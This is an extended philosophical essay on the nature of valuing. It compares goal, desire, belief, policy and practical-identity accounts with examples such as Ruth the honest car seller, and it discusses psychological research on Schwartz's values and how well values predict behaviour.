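The second aim explains why Ruth won't lie to stop five other people from lying, but not why she would refuse to tell one lie today to avoid telling five next month. If she refuses that too, her aim has to be narrower still, something like not lying *now*.

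Calling honesty a goal may seem uninformative, because any act serves the goal of doing that act now. Nagel's two signs help somewhat. When a customer asks an awkward question, Ruth can answer it, decline to answer or send for a mechanic, and she can run her business so that she is seldom tempted to lie. The goal of doing one particular act would not have this plasticity. But Ruth won't lie now in order to lie less later, as she would if honesty were an ordinary goal for her. Robert Nozick calls such a restriction a side constraint, which limits how a person may pursue her goals and is not another goal to weigh against them. Ruth can make it her goal to be an honest seller, but the honesty she values is primarily a standard for her conduct rather than a result she is trying to produce.

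### Scanlon on friendship

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon objects to the idea that valuing something mainly means wanting more of it to exist. A person who values friendship has some reason to make new friends and to hope that others have friends too. But she mainly sees reasons to be a good friend, by being loyal, taking an interest in her friends' concerns and spending time with them. If a man betrayed one friend to gain several new ones, nobody would take this as a sign of how much he valued friendship.

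A defender of the comparison with goals can say that the man should have been trying to maintain the friendships he had. But suppose that betraying one old friend would save two other old friendships. He would maintain more friendships by doing it, but it would still be a strange way to value friendship. The goal has to be one of conduct again, namely to be a good friend to each of his friends. This is a real aim. A man who has it might visit a friend in hospital or let her sleep, depending on what she needs, and he apologises after a quarrel.

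Even so, friends often act without aiming to be good friends. A woman who drives across the city at night to collect a stranded friend wants to get him home. If her main aim were to be a good friend, she would be thinking more about herself than about him. Because she values the friendship, getting him home becomes her goal tonight, and listening to him complain about his job may be her goal next week. Valuing the friendship therefore explains her goals but is not itself one of them. Psychologists who define values as goals that span many situations may have something like this in mind.

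A fairly loose form of the condition is true of valuing. People who value something acquire goals because they value it, including goals to maintain something or to behave in a certain way, and they can fall short of those goals. It doesn't follow that they value a state of affairs and want as much of it as possible.

### The goals of organisms

*Valuation* connects goals and valuing much more closely. It argues that wherever there is a goal there is valuation, because some states are closer to the goal than others, and being closer is better. On this view, a bacterium climbing a gradient values the sugar. Richards, in *Evolutionary Naturalism and the Logical Structure of Valuation*, reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of evolution. He argues that a thing is good only in some respect, for some organism, in some environment. Feathers are good for keeping penguins warm but would not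 be good for a tapeworm inside an animal's gut. Something has value for an organism if it matters, or could matter, to the organism's survival and reproduction.

Richards may well be right about what is good for organisms, but something can be good for an organism that does not value it. As Bedau says, water is good for a plant even though the plant takes no interest in it. Whether an organism's biological goals are also its values depends on how well they meet the four conditions.

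The bacterium meets some of these conditions. It swims up the gradient without needing a further desire, if its swimming counts as motivated at all, and it is persistent and plastic. It responds to sugar this way throughout its life, though this organises only a narrow range of behaviour. It fails the guidance condition. In 1974, Adler and Wing-Wai Tso exposed *E. coli* to an attractant and a repellent together and found that the bacteria followed whichever signal was stronger. This is a kind of weighing, but there is no sign that the cell takes either chemical to count in favour of going one way. The rat that stops pressing for a food it has come to dislike is a better candidate, since it acts on something like a desire and a belief. But Quinn's man also acts on his beliefs, so passing the devaluation test doesn't show that the rat sees anything good in the food.

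Reproduction is a worse candidate than sugar, because many animals don't pursue it persistently. In 1983 the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Australia trying to mate with brown beer bottles, whose colour and small glass bumps resemble the female's wing cases. One male stayed on his bottle while ants bit him. If reproduction were his goal by Nagel's two signs, he would have left the bottle and looked for a female. He seems to be pursuing something brown, shiny and bumpy, because doing so usually led to offspring in the past.

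A person's values can differ even more from her biological goals. Natural selection favours reproduction, but a couple who use contraception for thirty years aren't failing to live up to their values. The woman with a fever doesn't value a temperature of 39°C, though her body maintains it. A biological goal can become a value, as when a man who has survived a heart attack starts to care about his health and turns down a promotion to protect it. His body was already regulating his blood pressure, but health became one of his values only when he began to treat it as a reason for acting.

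## Whether values organise what a person does over time

If the man who survived a heart attack really values his health, he will do more than turn down one promotion. He will probably change what he eats, worry when he misses a check-up and feel pleased when his blood pressure falls. According to the fourth condition, a value organises what a person does, feels and notices in this way over months or years. Philosophers disagree about whether valuing causes this pattern or is the pattern itself.

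### Barak and the two accounts of valuing

Jahn and Beck call these views the layer account and the surface account. On the layer account, valuing something is a mental state behind a person's dispositions to act, feel and deliberate, and those dispositions are only evidence that she values it. The state could be a belief, as Smith thinks, or a kind of desire, as Lewis thinks.

Their main example is Barak, the depressed man who still says that he values his partnership. At first he works hard to resolve tensions with his partner Abby, shares her ups and downs and gives weight to her needs. Both accounts imply that he values the partnership. Then trouble at work, lost friendships and poor health wear him down. He starts to forget what Abby needs, but he can still talk the problem through with her and tells her that he values what they have. The layer account still implies that he does. The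 surface account gives no clear answer, because it doesn't specify how many dispositions are enough. Finally, he loses nearly all of these dispositions to depression. The surface account now implies that he no longer values the partnership, but a layer theorist can take his word as evidence that the underlying state has survived.

His word is not very strong evidence. People can be sincerely wrong about what they value, and Barak has reasons to want what he says to be true, including not wanting to hurt Abby. Jahn and Beck discuss a teacher who sincerely says that girls can be as good at maths as boys but consistently overestimates the boys. Some philosophers explain her behaviour by saying she has two conflicting representations, one she draws on when she speaks and another when she teaches. Barak's assurances to Abby might likewise come from a state that has little to do with how he treats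 her.

A surface theorist could also argue that depression might stop Barak's dispositions from showing without destroying them, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it wouldn't break if dropped. Jahn and Beck avoid this reading by defining a disposition as what someone would do in given circumstances. On that definition, being disposed to consider Abby's needs is different from being disposed to consider them when not depressed, and Barak has lost the first, which they treat as the one that matters. But they admit that surface theorists could disagree about which dispositions matter.

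They also mention the possibility that a drug might lift Barak's depression and bring everything back. If it did, we would naturally say that he had valued the partnership all along, as with Stocker's depressed person. If the depression lifted and he remained indifferent to Abby, we would naturally say that he had stopped valuing the partnership, whatever he told her. Both accounts can use this test, so the case does not favour the layer account as much as it first seems to.

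### Schwitzgebel's case for dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, defends a surface account of all attitudes, on which having an attitude is mainly a matter of living in a certain way. Someone who values her marriage works through tensions without grudging the time, is alarmed by signs that her spouse's feelings have changed, and doesn't seriously consider an affair. Her disposition to say she values it is only a small part of this pattern.

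Schwitzgebel argues for this by imagining the pattern and the underlying state each without the other. Suppose aliens arrive who gladly trade two ounces of gold for one ounce of the metal molybdenum. They plan how to get more of it, picture the praise they will receive at home, and feel a pleasant swelling in their shoulders when a trade succeeds. Most people would say that the aliens value molybdenum more than gold. He thinks this would be true even if they turned out to be made of solid balsa wood.

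Conversely, suppose a brain scanner finds that a woman named Andi has the state that a rival theorist identifies with believing that giraffes are born six feet tall. If asked, Andi would guess three feet, and she would be surprised to hear that the answer is six. Schwitzgebel concludes that she doesn't have the belief. The same seems true of valuing. If a scanner found that a man represented his marriage as valuable, but this had never affected anything he did, felt or thought, few people would say that he valued it.

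A layer theorist's best reply is that only an underlying state explains behaviour. Suppose we say that Ruth told the buyer about the crack because she values honesty. If valuing honesty is just a pattern that includes telling buyers about cracks, our explanation looks like that of the doctor in Molière's play, who says that opium makes people sleep because it has a power to make people sleep.

Explanations of this kind are more informative than they look, because they rule out other explanations and support predictions. If a vase broke because it was fragile, it wasn't a sturdy vase hit with a hammer, and similar vases would probably break in similar falls. If Ruth spoke because she values honesty, she wasn't just afraid of a lawsuit, and she would also have told a buyer who couldn't sue. Schwitzgebel adds that if fragility can cause a vase to break, an attitude can cause behaviour in the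 same sense. But a materials scientist can explain why the vase is fragile, and the surface account offers no similar explanation of why Ruth values honesty.

In *Two-Layer Metaphysics* (2024), Schwitzgebel replies that it doesn't need to. He separates what makes it correct to say that someone believes something from what in her head produces the pattern. Cognitive scientists may discover that in humans the pattern depends on stored representations, but those representations would count as beliefs only because they produce it. Suppose an alien, Rudolfo, works as a tax lawyer, reminds his clients that their taxes are due on 15 April and gets anxious when they are late. If the right dispositions guarantee the right inner workings, requiring those workings for belief adds nothing. If they don't, we would have to dissect Rudolfo, or measure his reaction times in subtle tests, before we could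 say he believes taxes are due in April.

This resembles the distinction between a role and its occupant, and Lewis's use of that distinction suggests a compromise. Lewis thought that a madman could be in pain even if his pain had none of the usual causes or effects, because he would be in the state that plays the role of pain in people generally. Schwitzgebel agrees with Lewis about aliens but not about madmen. If Lewis's idea is applied to valuing, Barak could value his partnership while depressed, provided that he is still in the state that normally produces the pattern.

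Jahn and Beck think the choice between the two accounts depends partly on what people want the concept of valuing for. A psychologist may want to explain behaviour, whereas Schwitzgebel wants people to examine themselves honestly. He worries that a man who treats women as stupid can take comfort in his egalitarian principles if his values are whatever he sincerely endorses. A difficulty, according to Jahn and Beck, is that someone might adopt the surface account because it encourages self-examination, apply it to himself, and find that he doesn't really value self-examination.

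On either account, the fourth condition doesn't require valuing to last any particular length of time. A prisoner who comes to value his freedom on the day of his release, and dies in an accident that night, did value it. His dispositions concern what he would have done in a range of circumstances, and he might have had them for only a few hours. Schwitzgebel allows for this, though he thinks a very brief attachment may not deserve a word like "love".

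### Schwartz's ten values

Psychologists have studied how closely people's values and behaviour correspond. Most use Shalom Schwartz's theory, which defines values as desirable goals that span situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Spanning situations distinguishes values from attitudes and norms, which concern particular actions or circumstances. Caring about peace and order at home, at work and in one's country is a value in this sense, but wanting a quiet carriage on the train is too specific to be one.

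Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, set out the ten values that Schwartz distinguishes.

| Value | What it aims at | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Equality, protecting the environment |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one often deals with | Honesty, loyalty |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Devoutness, humility |
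| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | Politeness, obedience |
| Security | Safety and stability | Social order, family security |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Wealth, authority |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Ambition, competence |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Enjoying life |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Daring, a varied life |
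| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Freedom, curiosity |

The ten values form a circle in which self-direction is next to universalism, and tradition and conformity share a segment. Neighbouring values serve compatible motives, while opposite values tend to conflict. Concern for others is opposite concern for one's own success, and openness to change is opposite a wish to keep things as they are. Researchers have tested the circle in more than 200 samples from over 70 countries. People who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbours highly too, but their ratings of the opposite values tend to be unrelated or lower.

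In Schwartz's original survey, people rate how important each of 56 values is as a guiding principle in their lives, on a nine-point scale. In a later questionnaire, they read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them, on a six-point scale. One version uses 57 descriptions to cover 19 narrower values, which Schwartz and his colleagues created by dividing his ten original values. According to the European Social Survey (2023), such measures are appealing because separate questions about religion, politics and work give only a piecemeal picture of what motivates people.

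Researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from their individual ratings, partly because some people choose high numbers for everything. Suppose Ruth and her brother both give honesty a 6, but her average rating is 4 and his is 6. Her score for honesty is then +2 and his is 0. The scores therefore measure what people put first rather than how much they care, and wouldn't show whether Ruth's brother cares intensely about everything.

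These questionnaires also measure only what people say is important to them, which is a small part of what the surface account counts as valuing. Barak might give the same answers during his depression as before it. Layer theorists may be more interested in how quickly people answer. Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007), in *Basic human values*, asked people to rate values presented in pairs, and the circle predicted how fast they answered. This suggests that people's values are connected in memory. On Schwitzgebel's view, though, we learn from such results how human beings come to have the pattern, not whether somebody values something.

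### How well values predict behaviour

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared people's values with how often they acted in ways that should express them. Each set of behaviours was most closely related to the value it was supposed to express, but the strength of the relation varied a lot. It was strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Social pressure is one likely reason for the difference. Most people keep promises to friends whatever they value, because their friends expect it, but few people are expected to go skydiving, so whether they do it depends more on their own values. Honesty comes under benevolence in Schwartz's scheme, so we might not learn much about how Ruth sells cars from how she rates benevolence.

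Bardi and Schwartz chose behaviours that they expected to express particular values. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, instead used a general list of 209 activities, from washing dishes to going to a casino. They asked 703 Polish people aged 16 to 72 how often they had done each activity in the past year, and compared the answers with their scores on the 19 narrower values. Most of the correlations were weak. The strongest included 0.37 between tradition and listening to religious programmes, 0.32 between independent thinking and buying books, and 0.26 between hedonism and getting drunk. The strongest positive correlation for caring for people close to them was 0.12, with writing poetry.

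A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance it accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9 per cent. If we use people's value scores to predict how often they do something, the average squared error will then be 9 per cent smaller than if we had guessed the average for everyone. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60 per cent of the people in the top half for the value will also be in the top half for the behaviour, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

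This is a weak relation, but the fourth condition is about patterns and not single acts. Whether someone who values tradition goes to church on a particular Sunday may depend on the weather or a sick child. If we add many acts together, such accidents partly cancel out. When each of k acts has a correlation of r with a value and a correlation of s with each of the other acts, their total has a correlation with the value of

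kr / √(k + k(k − 1)s).

For example, ten acts with r = 0.15 and s = 0.1 have a total that correlates 0.34 with the value.

Skimina and colleagues added together the ten acts most closely related to each value, and these totals correlated with the values at between 0.25 and 0.45, with an average of 0.32. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers picked the ten acts using the same data. If a value had no connection with any of the 209 acts, the ten largest correlations in a sample of 703 would still average about 0.09 by chance. If the acts were also unrelated to each other, their total would correlate with the value at about 0.28. Many of the acts are related, which lowers that figure, but the average of 0.32 would be more convincing if it were replicated in a new sample with the same acts. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the correlations of 0.45 for tradition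 and independent thinking.

Weak correlations can also hide real influence. One woman may work late because she wants a promotion, and another because she wants to pay for her brother's treatment. Both act on their values, but across many people the two motives could cancel out and leave no correlation between working late and either value. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors* uses a meta-analysis of helpful and harmful conduct to try to identify motives from the whole set of values that go with a behaviour. Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, argue that values are more closely related to behaviour among people who consider them more important. This makes sense if a value has to matter a fair amount to someone before it organises what they do. Someone who cares slightly about novelty, for example,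 may live much like someone who doesn't care about it at all.

A more serious weakness is that the same people often report both their values and their behaviour. Someone who likes to think of herself as adventurous may say that novelty is important to her and also remember more adventures than she had. Skimina and colleagues gave out the two questionnaires about two weeks apart, which makes people less likely to match their answers deliberately but doesn't change how they see themselves. The participants were also friends, relatives and acquaintances of psychology students, and 89 per cent of them believed in God, nearly all as Roman Catholics. The link between tradition and religious programmes may be weaker in other countries.

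In a second study, the same researchers relied less on memory. They contacted 374 people seven times a day for a week and asked what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes, and how important each of nine values had been to them while they did it. They collected reports of 9,416 acts, about 25 per person. Skimina and colleagues distinguish a value trait, what matters to a person in general, from a value state, what matters to her in a particular situation. A person who values benevolence is especially sensitive to occasions for helping someone, even though she isn't always doing so.

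The distinction is useful, but this study measured value states. If a man is helping his sister move house and says that helping others is important to him at that moment, he is mostly describing what he is doing. His answer doesn't show that a lasting concern for others led him to do it. A more informative study would measure people's values first and then have somebody else record what they do over the following year. Even that wouldn't completely settle whether the values or the behaviour came first, since a man who starts going to church to please his wife may come to value tradition as a result.

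### Changing and priming values

Experiments can help establish cause. In the first of five experiments, Maio and colleagues had students at Cardiff University rank 16 values, then showed them a made-up ranking that supposedly came from other students. For one group, this ranking put loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace at the top. The students read about the kind of people who hold such values and then ranked 16 different values. Compared with their first rankings, this group placed values of the same broad kind, such as forgiveness and social justice, an average of 2.3 places higher, and values of the opposite kind, such as wealth and authority, 2.6 places lower. In a control group that did a memory task instead, neither kind moved by more than about a quarter of a place.

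The opposing values fell while the values in the other two parts of the circle hardly changed. The ranking format doesn't explain this difference, since it only requires that some values fall when others rise. The made-up ranking didn't show this pattern either, because it put the opposing values at about the same level as the unrelated ones. So the experiment is fairly good evidence that people treat these values as connected. It is weaker evidence that their values changed, because the students had just read what their fellow students supposedly admired and may have adjusted their answers to fit in. The researchers left out the 9 of 175 students who showed any suspicion, but people can conform without suspecting anything.

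The other four experiments used priming, which brings an idea to mind in one task to see whether it affects behaviour in another. In one, 116 students unscrambled sentences that contained words such as "humble" and "moderate", words about excitement and variety, or the names of furniture. They then compared themselves with the average student on 40 traits. People usually rate themselves above average, and the words about humility weakened this tendency while the words about excitement strengthened it. In two others, priming security made people clean more and show less curiosity, and priming self-direction did the opposite. The last experiment, which had 112 participants according to the Common Cause Foundation, compared achievement with benevolence. Students primed with achievement did better at a word puzzle and gave the experimenter less help, while those primed with benevolence did worse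 at the puzzle and gave more help.

These results fit the circle neatly, but priming research has a poor record. RSA's *In search of a prime example* (2013) describes how people came to accept as fact that words about old age make people walk more slowly. When Stéphane Doyen and his colleagues repeated the experiment behind that claim in 2012, timing the walkers with infrared sensors, they found no effect. The priming experiments on values used small groups, so it would be unwise to rely on their results unless larger studies confirm them. Even if the effects are real, they show only what thinking about achievement does to someone for a few minutes, and a student can have achievement on her mind while caring very little about it.

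Changes outside the laboratory are more relevant to the fourth condition because they can last. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (2026) cites research linking major life events to changes in people's values. As the paper explains, the circular theory predicts that if having a child makes security more important to a woman, tradition and conformity will tend to become more important to her too, and stimulation may become less so.

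### Phobias and sociable temperaments

A lasting, well-organised pattern of behaviour need not come from valuing anything. Suppose a man is terrified of dogs. He rents a flat in a building that doesn't allow them, walks to work the long way round to avoid the park, turns down invitations from friends who have dogs, and notices every bark. His fear organises his life at least as much as honesty organises Ruth's. But he sees no value in a life without dogs, and he would be delighted to be cured by a therapist.

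A sociable temperament is a harder case, because people don't usually want to be rid of it. According to *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, psychologists typically define personality traits as relatively stable patterns of behaviour, thoughts and emotions. The surface account describes valuing in much the same way. Schwitzgebel welcomes the similarity. He thinks that being extraverted just means fitting a certain profile well enough, such as enjoying parties, being talkative and bringing people together, and that having an attitude is similar. He places some cases, such as loving children or liking to take it easy, between traits and attitudes. But a man can be sociable all his life without attaching importance to it. If he became quieter in his sixties, he might notice the change without feeling that he had let himself down.

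There is some evidence that traits and values are different. *Personality traits and personal values*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, found consistent but generally not large relationships between Schwartz's values and the five traits that psychologists study most. However, people mostly report what they are like on trait questionnaires, while they report what is important to them on value questionnaires. The results could therefore differ even if valuing were a kind of trait.

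A surface theorist can try to exclude the phobia by looking at how the man deliberates. This is difficult because he does treat a dog in the lane as a reason to take another route. But his reason is that he will panic, so if a pill stopped the panic, he would have no reason to avoid the dog. If Ruth took a pill that stopped her from ever feeling ashamed, she would still have her reason for telling the buyer about the crack, which is that he doesn't know about it. The sociable man may also see something good in company, and if he does, he values it to some extent. But his temperament would fill his evenings with people even if he didn't. Neither the phobia nor the temperament provides the guidance that the second condition requires, however much it organises what the person does.

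### Values and practical identity

Some philosophers think that a person's values are distinguished by their connection with who she is. Zhang, in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, explains the idea with three people in an ice cream shop. Peta thinks that ice cream sandwiches are good, but she is eating one only to win a bet. Peter comes every Sunday because he finds them delicious, and he would be upset if he had to give them up for his health. Petra studies desserts and the culture around them, and considers herself a connoisseur. If she could never taste ice cream again, she would lose part of her practical identity, which consists largely of the stances she takes towards herself, other people and her projects.

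Zhang calls Peter's attitude thin valuing and Petra's thick valuing. The difference isn't one of strength, because Peter could crave ice cream much more without becoming a connoisseur. But he could gradually become one by learning about regional varieties and visiting local shops when he travels. Zhang builds on Christine Korsgaard's view that people make themselves who they are by acting on conceptions of their identity. For example, a woman who sees herself as a teacher acts as she thinks a teacher should, and this helps make her one.

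Practical identity does explain something about Ruth that the pattern of her behaviour leaves out. Zhang mentions Somogy Varga's idea that people who identify with something in this way feel they have betrayed themselves if they fail to act on it. Ruth would probably feel this if she kept quiet about the crack. But if the man with the phobia stroked his neighbour's spaniel, he would be proud of himself, even though he would be breaking a habit of thirty years.

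A value doesn't have to be part of someone's identity. Peter, for example, clearly values ice cream sandwiches, but he thinks it would be ridiculous to say that they make him who he is. As Zhang says, this thin valuing may be the most common kind, and it covers most people's interest in pop music, fashion and travel. If valuing required a connection with identity, people would value far fewer things than they seem to.

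An identity can also organise the life of someone who doesn't value it. A man might run his family's firm for forty years, think of himself as his father's heir, and resent it the whole time. He isn't a thick valuer in Zhang's sense, because thick valuing also requires judging something good and wanting it mainly for the reasons that make it seem good. But then those requirements, not his identity, distinguish him from Petra.

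Huckleberry Finn raises a different problem, because he doesn't see himself as someone who helps people escape from slavery and is ashamed of having done it. His concern for Jim isn't part of his practical identity if that identity is just how he sees himself. We could count the stances he actually takes as part of his identity too, which would include his concern for Jim, but then we have to know what he values before we can say what his identity is.

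Zhang also discusses Jojo, a character invented by the philosopher Susan Wolf. Jojo grows up admiring his father, a cruel dictator, and becomes just like him. In Zhang's version, he grows up in isolation and never has the chance to learn how to question what his father teaches him. Zhang concludes that Jojo values cruelty thickly but that his values are not his own. This may be right about authenticity, but cruelty guides Jojo's decisions and shapes his feelings and plans as thoroughly as honesty does Ruth's, so he meets the fourth condition as well as she does.

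## Desires, beliefs, policies and sentiments as candidates

Jojo clearly values cruelty, because his desires, beliefs, feelings and actions all favor it. In many people, these don't all agree. Irena played the violin in an amateur orchestra for twelve years, until she moved to another city for work. The violin has been on top of her wardrobe for nine years, but she still says playing is one of the things she values most. Philosophers have identified valuing with desires, beliefs, policies and sentiments, among other states. Whether Irena is right depends on which of these states valuing is, and on whether she has it.

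### Wanting and being attracted

The simplest proposal is that valuing playing is wanting to play. But "want" has two senses. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) explains them with a story by Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, a man badly wants to go for a walk. Then a note comes from a deeply depressed acquaintance who relies on his company. The man visits him with a sinking heart, and later says he didn't want to visit at all. A listener might object that nobody forced him, so he must have wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk.

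Heathwood thinks both are right. In the behavioural sense, someone desires a thing if she is disposed to do whatever she believes would bring it about, and what she wants most is whatever she would choose. In the other sense, she desires a thing if she is genuinely attracted to it, so that it appeals to her and she looks forward to it with some enthusiasm. The man had a behavioural desire to make the visit, but only the walk attracted him.

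Irena is free most evenings, and she watches television. In the behavioural sense, she wants to watch television more than she wants to play music. But when a Brahms sonata comes on in the car, the fingers of her left hand start moving on the steering wheel, and she longs to be playing. She may be strongly attracted to something she never chooses.

Behavioural desire best meets the first condition, motivating by itself, because by definition nobody does anything voluntarily without it. It does worst on guidance. Quinn's man has a behavioural desire to turn on radios, and Heathwood adds a case of Derek Parfit's in which someone injects you with an addictive drug. You then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and you always have plenty of the drug. You might seek and get one every day for forty years without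 valuing it at all.

A behavioural desire can also be very strong without organising anything a person does. In an example Heathwood takes from Fred Feldman, Lois is showing children round a museum when she overhears a visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one of the dinosaurs. She now wants not to be eaten by a dinosaur, and would choose that over nearly everything else she wants that day, but the desire doesn't change what she does that afternoon.

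Heathwood asks which desires make a person's life go better when they are satisfied, and answers that only attractions do. Requiring attraction for valuing as well would exclude Parfit's addict, who lacks it, but it would also seem to exclude Gosling's man, who presumably values helping people who depend on him even though the visit has no appeal for him. Heathwood points out that people whose feelings fit their ideals usually find some appeal in acting on them, or would feel guilty if they didn't. That is often true, but this man still seems to value helping on a day when his feelings don't fit. Attraction also accounts for guidance no better than behavioural desire does, since Watson's cases show that people can feel drawn to something they see no reason to do.

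Desires of both kinds can pass within an afternoon. In *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014) distinguish how strong a desire is at a given moment from how well it survives experience, new information and reflection. Someone might want equally strongly to watch late-night films and to play the guitar, but lose the first desire after a little thought and keep the second. They call lasting desires robust and argue that these help make up a person's distinctive personality. Irena's longing is fragile if it has always gone by the time she parks, but if it has survived nine years of good reasons for giving up, it is robust and comes closer to meeting the fourth condition.

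But wanting something robustly is not enough for valuing it. As Sayre-McCord and Smith say, a desire can be robust because of an addiction or a childhood trauma. They think an alcoholic's desire to get drunk may be a central part of who she is, even if she sincerely wishes it had no effect on what she does. It would be odd to say that she values getting drunk.

### Wanting to want

Some philosophers conclude that valuing is a special kind of desire. According to Jahn and Beck, Gilbert Harman holds this view but says he can't specify which kind. Lewis does specify the kind, since he thinks valuing something is desiring to desire it.

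The idea comes from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which describes an unwilling addict who wants to take a drug and also wants to refrain from taking it. Both are first-order desires, because they are about taking the drug. He also has a second-order desire, a desire about his desires, because he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. Lewis similarly imagines a thoughtful addict who wants his high but hates himself for wanting it. This addict doesn't desire an ordinary, sober state of mind, but he wants to desire it. Lewis says that this man values sobriety, and this seems right.

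Lewis's definition also counts Irena as valuing playing, even if Brahms no longer affects her and she misses the longing she used to feel, because she wants to want to play. But if this second-order desire moves her to do anything, it will be something like hanging the violin on the living-room wall in the hope that the old feeling comes back. She would then be trying to change her own mind, but she says she values playing. Lewis accepted that the connection with action is loose. Someone who values a thing will desire it if her desires are as she wants them to be, and she will pursue it if no stronger desire gets in the way. Wanting to want therefore does worst on the first condition, while plain desire does best.

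Lewis's account does better on guidance, because it separates the addict's craving from the desire he would like to act on, but it still gets some cases wrong. Huck is ashamed of his concern for Jim and would probably be glad to lose it, so Lewis would have to say that Huck doesn't value Jim's freedom. Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't value it or intend to take it. Lewis could reply that the doctor wants the craving only as a means, and that valuing requires wanting a desire for its own sake.

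That reply makes it harder to explain the unwilling addict, because he seems to have a further purpose too. *Explaining Higher-Order Desires* (2008), a blog post, presents this as a puzzle. Perhaps the addict wants to lose his craving because it is bad for his health, and he wants to be healthy. But his desire for health also gets in the way of taking heroin. Since he wants heroin more than he wants health, the same reasoning should give him an even stronger desire to stop caring about his health. Few addicts seem to want that. A likely explanation is that he thinks health is worth wanting and heroin isn't, and that he wants to lose the craving because of this opinion. In that case, the second-order desire is evidence of what he values, but having that desire is not the same as valuing.

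This supports Watson's objection that a higher-order desire is just one more desire. Frankfurt later required that the person be satisfied with her second-order desire, meaning that no desire of a still higher order opposes it. That avoids an endless series of desires, but a desire may be unopposed only because she has never thought about it. Sayre-McCord and Smith note that Frankfurt came to deny that his account could explain valuing.

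Lewis stops at the second order, and his definition suggests a good reason to stop there. If valuing is wanting to want, then a third-order desire is a desire to value something. A man who marries into a musical family may not mind being indifferent to opera but wish that he did. He would like to value opera but doesn't, and a third-order definition would wrongly imply that he does. This deals with the endless series of desires, but it doesn't answer Watson, because it assumes that valuing belongs at the second order.

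### Believing that there is a reason

If Smith is right that valuing something is believing it valuable, Irena values playing as long as she believes there is a reason to play. She may believe this as firmly as ever. If a friend asks whether she should take it up again, she says yes at once and explains why.

A belief of this kind is well suited to guiding action, because deliberating is largely working out what there is reason to do. It is less clear that the belief meets the first condition. In the symposium with Lewis, Smith argued that someone who judges an act desirable is normally motivated without any further judgement or desire. Irena isn't depressed or exhausted, so if she has been completely unmoved, Smith has to say that she is irrational. He could instead say that she has always had some motivation to play. This is possible, but other desires would have had to outweigh it on more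 than three thousand evenings.

The belief account also seems to count too many people as valuing things. Zhang describes a music lover who learned in a college course that death metal has distinctive musical merits and has been to several concerts. She still judges it to be good, but it gives her headaches, so she decides never to go again. Few people would say that she values death metal. Smith could reply that she believes only that other people have reason to listen to it. But she probably thinks that its merits give her some reason to listen too, which the headaches outweigh. Similarly, Irena believes that the oboe is as worthwhile to play as the violin, but she has never felt that it was missing from her life.

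Of the four conditions, the one a belief meets least well is being like a goal. Irena can be entirely right that there is reason to play without trying to achieve anything. Adopting Smith's definition would also make Lewis's account circular. Lewis explains being valuable as being what we are disposed to value, so if valuing something were believing it valuable, each idea would depend on the other. Smith avoids this circle only if he can explain what a reason is without mentioning valuing.

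Some philosophers try to bring belief and desire closer together by claiming that people want things only because they think them good in some way. This fits desires that people reach by thinking. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel observes that hunger comes over a person, whereas someone who finds the refrigerator empty comes to want to go shopping by working out what to do. The view is much harder to accept for hunger, and for temptation, where people want what they think they would be better off without. *The Primacy of the Passions* defends the opposite view, that desire comes first and value is constituted by the structure that reflection and deliberation impose on it.

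Neither order seems to hold for everything people value. Irena took up the violin at seven because her parents made her, grew to love the sound, and only much later came to believe that playing was worthwhile. At thirty she decided she ought to try chamber music, though she had no wish to, and within a few months she was looking forward to it all week.

### Bratman's policies

Alfred Mele, whose account Zhang discusses, describes valuing something as both wanting it and judging it good. But someone can have the desire and the judgement without the two being closely connected. Irena might want to play at an office party because it would impress her manager, and separately believe that playing is good. This hardly counts as valuing, as Zhang argues about the woman who eats an ice cream sandwich to win a bet.

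On Michael Bratman's account, a person values something if she desires it and has a policy of treating that desire, when she deliberates, as providing an end that justifies action. A policy is an intention that covers many occasions, such as the intention to wear a seat belt whenever one drives. When Irena was in the orchestra, she had a policy of counting her wish to play as a reason to keep Tuesdays free and as a reason against taking a job that involved a lot of travel. Because of this policy, she didn't have to reconsider whether music mattered each time such a choice came up.

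Bratman has a good reason for preferring a policy to a judgement. Irena thinks that learning Greek, growing vegetables and playing the oboe are all as worthwhile as playing the violin, but she can't do them all. Her judgements don't settle which of these activities will have a special place in her plans, so she settles that by adopting a policy.

This account does best on the fourth condition. Sayre-McCord and Smith quote Bratman's claim that intentions and policies play central roles in organising people's lives over time. The account also explains what changed when Irena moved. She took a flat with thin walls without asking about the neighbours, accepted a job without asking about the hours, and didn't consider whether she would have time to practise. She had dropped the policy without noticing, so on Bratman's account she stopped valuing playing at about that time, whatever she still believes.

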